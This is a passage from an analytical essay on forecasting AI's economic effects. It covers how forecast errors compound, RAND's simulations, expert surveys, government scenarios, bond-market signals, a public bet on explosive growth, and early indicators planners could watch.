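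The main reply is that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. If a project needs six months of thinking and six months of laboratory work, thinking 60 times as fast shortens it from 12 months to about 6.1, and even infinitely fast thinking would leave the six months of laboratory work. AI research has the same problem, because companies have to train a new model before they can learn how good it is. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The shortest loops involve only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly.

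But a better researcher might need fewer experiments. If the AI in this example could predict the results of three-quarters of the laboratory work well enough to skip it, the project would take about 1.6 months, a speed-up of more than sevenfold. Human scientists already use theory and simulation to avoid some experiments, and nobody knows how much further a more intelligent AI could take this. The answer probably varies by field. A clinical trial that measures five-year survival would still take five years, unless researchers and regulators came to trust an earlier sign that the drug works.

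## How the uncertainties compound over time

Forecasters are unsure about robotics, returns to scale and returns to intelligence, all of which affect how large the economy will be in a given year. How fast the combined error grows depends on what they get wrong. One bad year adds a limited error to a forecast, while a wrong growth rate adds more error every year. A mistake about whether growth is speeding up soon causes a larger error than either.

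### Three sources of error

Suppose growth in year t is

growth = g + a × t + e

where g is the starting growth rate, a is the amount by which growth changes each year, and e is that year's shock, such as a recession. In logarithms, yearly growth rates simply add up to total growth, so the errors add up too.

Shocks partly cancel. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, their variances add, and after h years the error in log output has a standard deviation of σ√h. An error in g never cancels because it recurs every year, so it adds σ_g × h. An error in a counts once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third and so on, which adds up to roughly σ_a × h²/2. If the three sources are independent of one another, then

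variance of log output = σ²h + (σ_g × h)² + (σ_a × h²/2)²

The inputs in the next table are illustrative, not estimates. The percentages are in logarithms, and the larger errors appear as factors.

| Source of error | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly shocks, σ = 2% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Growth rate, σ_g = 0.5 points | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
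| Growth rate, σ_g = 5 points | 5% | 20% | factor of 1.65 | factor of 2.7 |
| Yearly change in growth, σ_a = 1 point | 0.5% | 8% | factor of 1.65 | factor of 7.4 |

Shocks and an uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points about the growth rate together give a standard deviation of 4.5 percent after four years and 13 percent after 20. If the uncertainty about the growth rate is 5 points instead, the standard deviation is 20 percent after four years and a factor of 2.7 after 20. If forecasters are also unsure by one point a year about how growth is changing, it rises to 22 percent after four years and a factor of 9.4 after 20.

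The first of these cases resembles an ordinary economy. If a forecaster estimated average growth from 16 years of data, with shocks of 2 percent, the estimate would have an uncertainty of 0.5 points (2 divided by the square root of 16). The shocks would then cause most of the forecast error for the first 16 years. With an uncertainty of 5 points, they would do so for only two months.

Rare but severe recessions would not much change how the uncertainties compound over time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) examines the same kind of model, a steady trend plus random shocks, and reports that making some shocks extremely large increases forecast errors mostly at short horizons.

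Leaving out uncertainty about the growth rate is a more serious mistake, and official forecasters have made it. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) reports that Müller and Watson attributed the similarity between the Congressional Budget Office's ranges for GDP and their own to two offsetting omissions. The office had ignored uncertainty about its model's parameters, which made its ranges too narrow, and the possibility that fast growth tended to give way to slow growth in the calm decades after the mid-1980s, which made them too wide.

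The formula also shows how far ahead a forecast stays within a given tolerance. If a planner can accept a standard deviation of up to a factor of two, a forecast with a growth uncertainty of 0.5 points is good enough for about 130 years, although average growth would probably drift over such a long period. With an uncertainty of 5 points, the forecast is good enough for 14 years, and adding the uncertainty about the yearly change cuts that to just under ten.

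### Being wrong about the date

A forecaster might know exactly how fast AI-driven growth will be and still not know when it will start. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output grows by 15.4 percent in the last year, compared with 2 percent without AI. If an economy jumped straight from the lower rate to the higher one, a one-year delay would reduce its growth that year by 13.4 percentage points. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, so output would differ by a factor of e^0.134, or about 14 percent. A three-year error would change output by about 50 percent, and a five-year error would almost double or halve it.

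Once both paths are growing at 15.4 percent, the percentage gap between them stops widening. A one-year error in timing therefore changes a forecast for 2060 by the same percentage as one for 2040, whereas the effect of an error in the growth rate increases over time. But if growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening, because the earlier path is always a year ahead. At 30 percent growth, the gap would be about 27 percent.

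Forecasts of the growth rate have the opposite problem. If a finance ministry expects the jump in 2032 and it comes in 2033, its growth forecast will be more than 13 points too high for one year and exactly right after that.

### Futures that split apart

The possible futures may form separate groups with almost nothing between them, because some of the unknowns have threshold effects. A small change in the returns to research can decide whether growth accelerates or fades, and robots either can or cannot do the last essential task. The variance formula doesn't capture this separation because it represents the future as a single range with the most likely outcome in the middle.

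Suppose growth from 2030 will be either 2.5 or 15 percent a year. The table sets output in 2030 to 1.

| | Output in 2035 | Output in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5% | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| Growth of 15% | 2.01 | 16.4 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 1.57 | 9.0 |
| Average, if fast growth has a 10% chance | 1.22 | 3.1 |

In 2035 the fast economy is 78 percent larger than the slow one, and in 2050 it is ten times as large. Shocks and a 0.5-point uncertainty about each growth rate would spread each outcome by only about 13 percent by 2050, so the two ranges would not overlap. The equal-odds average of 9.0 would be a poor forecast in either case. A government that based its pension plans on it would promise far too much if growth were slow and far too little if growth were fast.

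Growth in average output can also accelerate even when each possible economy grows at a constant rate. If fast growth has a 10 percent chance, average output grows by 4 percent a year between 2030 and 2035, but by 5.8 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. The rate rises because the fast economy makes up a growing share of the average.

### When the unknowns depend on one another

Adding up variances as if the unknowns were independent also misstates the extremes. If thinking turns out to be very productive, AI will probably help engineers design robots and find substitutes for scarce materials, which could bring capable robots sooner and make increasing returns to scale more likely.

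For example, suppose that rapid software progress, capable robots and increasing returns each have a one-in-three chance. Suppose also that all three depend on whether thinking is very productive, which has a one-in-three chance of being true. If it is true, each of the three is 80 percent likely; otherwise each is 10 percent likely. Each still has a one-in-three chance overall, but the probabilities of their combinations change.

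| Outcome | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| All three happen | 4% | 17% |
| One or two happen | 67% | 34% |
| None happens | 30% | 49% |

The link between the uncertainties makes an extreme boom four times as likely, and also makes little change much more likely. A forecaster who assumed the uncertainties were independent would put too much weight on moderate outcomes.

According to *GATE*, users of Epoch AI's GATE model can select ready-made bundles of parameter values, such as one with parameters at the 95th percentile of published estimates. The results of such a bundle are a 95th-percentile forecast only if the parameters move together perfectly. If five independent parameters had equal effects on log output, the chance of an outcome at least that high would be about 1 in 8,500, rather than 1 in 20.

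Some feedbacks narrow the range of forecasts by slowing growth when it is fast. Fast growth would make land and energy scarcer and could raise the return that savers demand. Governments might also restrict AI more tightly if it improved quickly. Forecasters have little evidence about how strong any of these feedbacks are.

### RAND's thousand simulations

One way to handle many unknowns is to run a model repeatedly with different values. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, RAND, 2025) uses 1,000 pairs of simulations from 2025 to 2045, with each pair starting from the same economy. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but never works without them. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people in both production and research. The economy spends part of its output on computing hardware, which runs agents, and their work raises output and pays for more hardware.

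Sytsma chose the values with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into slices and draws from every slice, so even a limited number of runs covers the whole range.

| What varies between runs | Range |
|---|---|
| Saving, as a share of GDP | 20 to 30% |
| Investment in computing hardware, as a share of GDP | 0.3 to 10% |
| AI agents per unit of computing hardware | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
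| Human workers one agent can replace in production | 1 to 10 |
| Human researchers one agent can replace | 1 to 20 |
| Extra research from using AI as a tool | 10 to 90% |
| Earliest year in which agents can copy themselves | 2026 to 2030 |
| Response of the number of agents to cheaper computing (elasticity) | 0.1 to 1 |
| Change in how quickly ideas get harder to find as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 |

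Sytsma labels most of the AI parameters as highly speculative or pure speculation.

| | Average growth, mean of runs | Average growth, median run | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's. The difference in a typical run is much smaller, since growth of 4.6 percent for 20 years makes an economy only about 1.7 times as large as growth of 2 percent does. A few runs pull up the average, including some in which Agent World's output is several orders of magnitude larger. If two of the 1,000 runs ended with a thousandfold difference, they would account for more than half of the 3.55. In 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World because it has too few agents and they are not very productive.

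The runs also show a threshold that separates very different growth outcomes. When agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, they add little to growth. When they make up more than 90 percent, Sytsma's figures for the advantage in annual growth by 2045 range from 15 to more than 30 percentage points in different passages.

The number of agents per unit of hardware accounts for more of the difference between runs than any other input. Its range spans a factor of 1,000, and there is no direct evidence for any value within it. The spread of results therefore depends partly on how the modeler chooses to represent this uncertainty. If every value is equally likely, 90 percent of runs have more than 0.001 agents per unit, but only a third do if every tenfold interval is equally likely.

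Some of Sytsma's other estimates depend heavily on the tail of the distribution and on the end date. For example, Sytsma estimates that the safety or other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP to justify giving up Agent World's extra output until 2045, if the planner hardly minds risk. For a very cautious planner, who gives less weight to the richest runs, the figure is 1.2 times. If the growth gap continues after 2045, the range becomes 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

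If agents could first copy themselves a year earlier, the estimated benefit would be 60 percent of GDP in the median run and between 20 and 380 percent in the middle 90 percent of runs, at a discount rate of 8 percent. The method compares each year's output with the next year's, so it counts ordinary growth as part of the benefit. An economy that always grew at 2 percent would show a benefit of about 20 percent of GDP, which suggests that the lowest values have little to do with AI.

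### Whether the range includes errors in the model

All 1,000 runs use the same equations, so their spread does not reflect the chance that the equations are wrong. In Agent World, AI agents are perfect substitutes for people in production, which rules out weak links. Sytsma chose this assumption to get an upper bound and acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if production required both AI and people. Varying the parameters in the table cannot test this assumption. The model also leaves out energy limits, unemployment, political resistance and AI accidents.

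A single structural assumption, whether AI can work without people, changes mean annual growth by 3.8 percentage points between the two worlds. Yet each set of runs holds that assumption fixed.

The same arithmetic applies to separate models. Suppose one model predicts growth of 2.5 percent and another predicts 10 percent, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A forecast that weighted them equally would have a standard deviation of 3.9 points, nearly four times that of either model.

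The GATE paper says that trying different parameter values cannot fully address the model's structural limitations. One example it gives is the omission of technological progress outside AI. Including it would often have produced accelerating growth and unlimited future consumption, which the model's method of finding the best investment plan cannot easily handle. The omission therefore narrows GATE's range of results for a reason unrelated to evidence about the economy.

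Several independently built models would give a better idea of structural error, but only if they did not share the same assumptions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that outsiders test the most influential AI forecasting models and compare their predictions with outcomes. They also point out that too few AI forecasts have reached their target dates for anyone to judge how well forecasters estimate their own uncertainty.

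### How quickly the inputs go out of date

Forecasts whose dates have passed show that estimates of AI progress can become outdated within months. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
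| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

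Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most about both tests in the table but still greatly underestimated progress. He blames part of his error on assuming a pace halfway between the long-run average and the faster pace seen since 2024, but the faster pace continued.

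Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Near-term GDP forecasts can be right even when the AI forecasts behind them are badly wrong, because firms still use AI for only a small share of their work. As AI spreads, errors in the AI forecasts will affect GDP forecasts more. In the formula used by Acemoglu and by Korinek and colleagues, the estimated productivity gain is proportional to the share of work done with AI. Using a share of 5.7 percent instead of 4 percent would raise the estimate by more than 40 percent. That difference is negligible while the gain is tiny, but not once the gain is large.

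Todd's conclusion does not hold for every set of forecasts. Participants in the survey analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were, as a group, about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Other forecasters expected too much progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress they had helped write. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

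Individual forecasts have become outdated even faster. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI would be able to complete software tasks with a median length of 24 hours by the end of the year, as measured by METR, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her software forecasts much too conservative. The new model's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her range for the end of the year.

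The AI Futures Project's experience is similar. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's forecasts had become slightly earlier and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave only a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Twelve weeks later, in response to METR's report, Lifland and colleagues moved that date to 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

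The revised forecast draws on several methods, most of which point to a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the methods are not independent, since several use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research. If that estimate is wrong, every method that uses it will be wrong too.

Small changes in the date when fast growth begins have large effects on long-run forecasts. If the start of 15.4 percent growth moves by one year, later output changes by 14 percent, about as much as seven years of ordinary growth. Sarma and colleagues report that the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved by 13 years between two large surveys of AI researchers conducted a year apart. A 13-year shift in the start of fast growth would change later output nearly sixfold.

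### Limits that could narrow the range

The variance formula assumes that errors in growth continue indefinitely. If output eventually approaches a ceiling, uncertainty can shrink again. Suppose AI makes output four times as large as it would otherwise have been, and most of the gain arrives over about 11 years. The midpoint could be either 2035 or 2045.

| Year | Gain from AI, midpoint 2035 | Gain from AI, midpoint 2045 | Ratio between them |
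|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.18× | 1.00× | 1.2 |
| 2040 | 3.39× | 1.18× | 2.9 |
| 2050 | 3.99× | 3.39× | 1.2 |
| 2060 | 4.00× | 3.99× | 1.0 |

In this example, a forecast for 2060 is more accurate than one for 2040, because by 2060 it no longer matters when the change began. This holds only if the forecaster knows the ceiling. With three-quarters of tasks free, raising the elasticity of substitution from 0.3 to 0.75 makes the weak-link ceiling about 35 times as high, a much bigger difference than any in the table.

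Physical limits can at least rule out the most extreme outcomes. Sytsma cites a projection that AI data centers could need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030, which would support 327 million AI agents if each used one kilowatt. Ten billion agents would need about 30 times as much power, so the runs with the most agents may be impossible by 2045. The limit that Sytsma did include, a minimum computing price of 1 percent of the 2025 level, does not affect the results because the price, falling by the assumed 15 percent a year, would not reach it until 2053.

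A ceiling on output narrows a forecast only if the economy could reach it before the forecast's date. Over the next two decades, Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold limit excludes only average growth above 26 percent a year, so it doesn't help forecasters choose between 2 and 15 percent.

Slow diffusion could narrow the range much sooner. If businesses adopted AI so gradually that it added between zero and 1.5 points to annual growth, with every value equally likely, the growth uncertainty would be about 0.4 points. The standard deviation of output after 20 years would then be about 12 percent, instead of a factor of 2.7. Earlier technologies took decades to spread, which is some evidence for slow diffusion. But slow diffusion is itself a forecast about AI, and by the end of 2025 workers were using AI for a larger share of their tasks than most forecasters had expected.

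## Scenarios, conditional forecasts and bets for the years a model cannot reach

Governments have to plan for years that no growth model can reliably describe. For those years they can use scenarios, conditional forecasts and bets, which differ in what evidence could prove them wrong.

A scenario works out what follows from a set of assumptions. One example is "if AI can do half of all work by 2030 and businesses adopt it quickly, growth reaches 15 percent". This is wrong only if the conclusion does not follow from the assumptions. Growth of 2 percent would not refute it, because nobody said the assumptions would hold.

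A conditional forecast also starts from an "if", but it has to account for everything the condition leaves open, such as wars and new laws. Events can refute it only if the condition occurs, while an unconditional forecast can be tested whatever happens. If the forecast is a probability, though, one outcome is weak evidence of the forecaster's accuracy. Events with a 14 percent chance sometimes happen, so judging the forecaster takes many such forecasts.

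### A survey that asked for both kinds of forecast

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected both unconditional and conditional forecasts of the American economy from the same people. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The paper mostly reports the company and policy groups together as "AI experts". Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

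Three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people:

- **Slow:** AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

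Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The slow scenario already looks outdated for software, where AI systems had reached 12-hour tasks by mid-2026.

The survey's growth figures for 2030 and 2050 are yearly averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
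| 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2050, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Middle half of answers, 2030, rapid | 2.9 to 4.5% | 3.0 to 6.0% | 3.0 to 5.0% | 3.0 to 5.0% |
| Middle half of answers, 2050, rapid | 3.0 to 4.5% | 3.1 to 10.0% | 2.6 to 5.0% | 3.1 to 7.0% |

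Under rapid progress, the gap between economists' and AI experts' forecasts grows from 0.4 points in 2030 to 1.8 points in 2050. The AI experts also disagree with one another much more about 2050. The economists' best guesses stay close together, but the economists are less sure of them, and their typical 80 percent range widens from 1.2–5.5 percent in 2030 to 1.0–7.0 percent in 2050.

Even with AI that outperforms people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. In their written explanations, the economists mention slow adoption, an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

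Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario accounts for 79 percent, disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario for 16 percent, and disagreement about which scenario will happen for only 0.3 percent. This contradicts Cunningham's conclusion, in his collection of forecasts, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress. But two people who both accept "rapid progress" may imagine AI with different capabilities, and the method would count some of that difference as disagreement about economics.

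The ambiguity is worse for 2050 because the scenarios don't describe AI after 2030. Someone forecasting 2050 under the slow scenario still has to guess at twenty more years of AI progress. For example, in the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster and participant, expected AI and robots to replace most human labor in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid.

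That superforecaster's median for American growth from 2030 to 2050 was 32 percent a year, with a 10th percentile of 11 percent and a 90th of 85 percent. These figures come from a related survey in February 2026 and cover all twenty years, so they are not strictly comparable with those in the table. Growth of 32 percent a year would make the economy about 260 times as large by 2050, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5 percent. At the 10th and 90th percentiles, it would be about 8 and 220,000 times as large.

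The blogger thinks many of the other forecasts are too low by a factor of about ten, and suspects that the AI company employees who saw the least impact were the most likely to find time to take part. Selection bias is a reasonable worry, since Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. They reweighted the economists by experience and region, but this cannot correct for differences in beliefs about AI.

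In the sister survey, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey, but the economists' median forecast for growth in 2030 was again 2.5 percent. The different samples may explain some of the gap in probabilities. Both surveys predate METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had accelerated.

### Whether a number for 2050 means anything

The medians support the objection that these surveys ask for numbers beyond anyone's informative horizon. American growth averaged 2.4 percent in 2021–2025, and a median forecast of 2.5 percent for 2050 can hardly be much more accurate than that average. Respondents may even have copied that average, since the survey displayed historical data prominently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this might have anchored the answers.

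Some participants doubted the value of the growth figures. One economist quoted in the blog entered 20 percent growth for a future of "material utopia for all" but added that such numbers "become somewhat meaningless". *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the main survey, reports that some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts questioned whether American GDP would still be a relevant measure, or whether the United States would still exist. In such a future, even a forecaster who was right about the technology could have no sensible growth rate to report.

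The reply is that decisions about pensions, public debt and infrastructure need some number. Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP, pays a real interest rate of 3 percent and otherwise balances its budget. If growth is 2.5 percent, its debt will be 113 percent of GDP after 25 years. At 0.4 and 5 percent, the economists' typical 10th and 90th percentiles for 2050, it will be 189 and 62 percent. (Those percentiles are for a five-year average, so they probably overstate the range for 25 years.)

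A treasury has to assume some growth rate for these years, but the survey's median is only slightly better for this purpose than the historical average. The survey's range is more useful because the treasury can use it to test whether the budget could survive bad luck. The range may still be too narrow, since a forecast of 32 percent growth is far outside it.

Researchers will also be able to score the survey groups' forecasts for 2030 against the outcome. At most one of the three scenarios will match that outcome, so researchers will never be able to test most of the conditional forecasts.

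### Planning without probabilities

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios built from six uncertainties: what AI can do, who controls it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many workers it displaces and how well countries cooperate. The office explicitly does not assign likelihoods to the scenarios. It also assumes that the British government does nothing in response, so that officials can test policies against each scenario.

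| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economic result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Minimal uplift |
| Open Frontier | Same | Modest uplift, considerable job losses in some sectors |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Growth returns to early-2000s rates |
| Transformation Economy | Same | Recession-level unemployment cancels most of the gain |
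| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Growth at the level of the postwar boom |

The third and fourth scenarios have the same AI but very different economies. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, firms replace workers, consumers spend less and much of the profit goes abroad. A plan to pay for retraining out of income tax might work in Augmented Growth but fail in Transformation Economy, where tax revenue falls as welfare spending rises. An official who had only one growth forecast could easily miss this risk.

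The scenarios are much less help in deciding how much to spend. Insurance against Take-Off might be worth a lot if its probability is 20 percent and little if it is 0.1 percent, and the office gives no basis for choosing between those probabilities. Unlike the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, the office's describe growth mostly in words. One of the few figures is that the economy in Augmented Growth could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, which is only about 2.9 percent a year. None of the five scenarios includes explosive growth by 2030, though the outlook to 2040 for Take-Off mentions "unprecedented levels".

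The set is also almost impossible to refute, because the office says the real future will combine elements of several scenarios. Scenarios can still go out of date. These replace a set from 2023, and even the lowest capability score now represents AI that is substantially better than the systems of 2026.

### Interest rates as a forecast

The debt calculation above held the interest rate at 3 percent, but some economists argue that investors' expectations about AI can be inferred from the rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the standard theory of saving, in which savers who expect faster growth demand a higher return. People who expect AI to cause human extinction have less reason to save, so that belief should raise interest rates too.

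Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and surveys of expected inflation covering 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. Their original post, *AGI and the EMH*, noted that real rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

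Even if the theory is right, the signal is weaker than it seems. Suppose impatience adds 1 percentage point to the interest rate, and each point of growth adds another point. Suppose also that investors think growth over the next 30 years will average either 2 or 15 percent.

| Chance of 15 percent growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 10.1% |
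| 100% | 16.0% |

A one-in-five chance of an enormous boom raises the rate by only 0.7 points. The bond's payment would be worth little to people the boom had already made rich, so its price depends mostly on the futures in which growth stays slow. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but changes in government borrowing or inflation risk could easily hide the effect of a 20 percent chance of it.

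Other models differ on the direction of the effect. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents one in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This can happen if AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that households competing to accumulate wealth before AI arrives could push rates up well before any breakthrough.

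Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". The kind of growth could matter. For example, if people expected AI to produce life-extending drugs that nobody can buy yet, they might save more to afford them.

Market data have not settled the dispute. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

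In the simplest model, that means each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations compatible with faster growth. AI might direct more income to wealthy households that save a lot, or improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. They can't tell which explanation is right.

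Bond prices have advantages over surveys because they change every day, cover the next 30 years, and reflect the views of investors who lose money when they are wrong. But forecasters have to choose a model to convert bond prices into growth expectations, and the models disagree even about whether good news for growth raises or lowers interest rates.

### Moll's bet

People making a bet can specify exactly what would settle it. In August 2026, Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on whether, by the end of 2033, American growth per person would reach 15 percent within a year. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side staked $60,000 against the other side's $240,000.

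The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count as growth until it passes that peak. The terms specify the official data series, count only humans in the population, and use the government's third estimate for the quarter to settle close cases. Moll's side wins if no quarter has qualified when the first estimate for the end of 2033 is published.

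The odds of four to one imply a probability of 20 percent, but they show only that one side thought the chance was higher and the other thought it was lower. The odds are also an imperfect guide to the bettors' beliefs, because money would probably be worth less to them in a booming economy. If a dollar were worth half as much after a win, the fast-growth side would need a probability above 33 percent to expect a gain. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, which may reduce this effect. The bet also has no escrow and relies on the participants' reputations.

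Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sees a genuine disagreement with neither side bluffing, and sides with Moll.

The bet's precise terms also limit what it can show. If growth were 10 percent every year from 2027 to 2033, the economy would almost double and Moll would still win. Growth of 12 percent in a single year would contradict his and Imas's claim that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely, but he wouldn't lose the bet. A win for Moll also wouldn't settle whether explosive growth starts in 2036. One bet can't show which side forecasts better in general, though many bets with different dates and thresholds would give a rough picture of what informed people expect.

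### Early indicators

Planners could also prepare for several paths and watch for signs of which one the economy is on. GDP growth is a poor early sign. Economists in the 2026 survey expected it to average 2.0 percent in 2025–2029 under slow progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. Ordinary fluctuations, if they stay as large as they have been since 1947, would give five-year average growth a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, nearly as large as the 1.3-point difference between the two scenarios. Most of the economists' other forecasts for 2030, such as unemployment and labor force participation, differ little between scenarios, but two differ widely.

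| Economists' median forecast for 2030 | 2024 estimate | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of American electricity use | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

These figures could show rapid adoption years before it appears in GDP, but adoption doesn't guarantee growth. In the British scenarios, AI use is highest in Transformation Economy, where the economy gains almost nothing.

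AI Frontiers proposes indicators, including wages, for the mechanisms on which the models disagree. If copywriters' pay falls while that of nurses and tradespeople holds up, AI is automating only the easier tasks, as Acemoglu expects. If wage gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain, AI is moving into harder tasks. But falling wages for office workers and rising wages for manual workers also fit the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15 percent. Wages can therefore show which work AI is taking over, but not how much output will rise.

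Labor's share of income has a similar problem. It falls in all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, and Axios reports that it reached a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. But it was already shrinking, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

Another of AI Frontiers' indicators is how deeply AI spreads into regulated fields such as health care. If adoption stalls there but continues elsewhere, rules and liability are probably holding it back. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favored the skeptics, with fewer than 10 percent of businesses in most sectors using AI.

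The indicator most relevant to the 2040s is whether discoveries increase with spending on computing instead of the number of researchers. AI Frontiers suggests tracking patents per research dollar, the time from a project's start to its first patent filing, and the success rate of clinical trials. In May, it found no upturn in scientific productivity. Since then, AI has solved a major open problem in mathematics and METR has found faster progress at Anthropic, so the first signs may be appearing in fields that need little besides thinking and computers. Patents and clinical trials could take years longer to show the effect, even if AI is already speeding up the research behind them.

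Indicators are most useful when planners decide beforehand how they will respond to them. For example, a pension agency could commit to redoing its projections if AI assisted more than 15 percent of work hours before 2029, a level above the economists' moderate forecast for 2030. The agency could make that commitment without knowing the growth rate for 2050, but it would need pension rules that it could still change in 2029.
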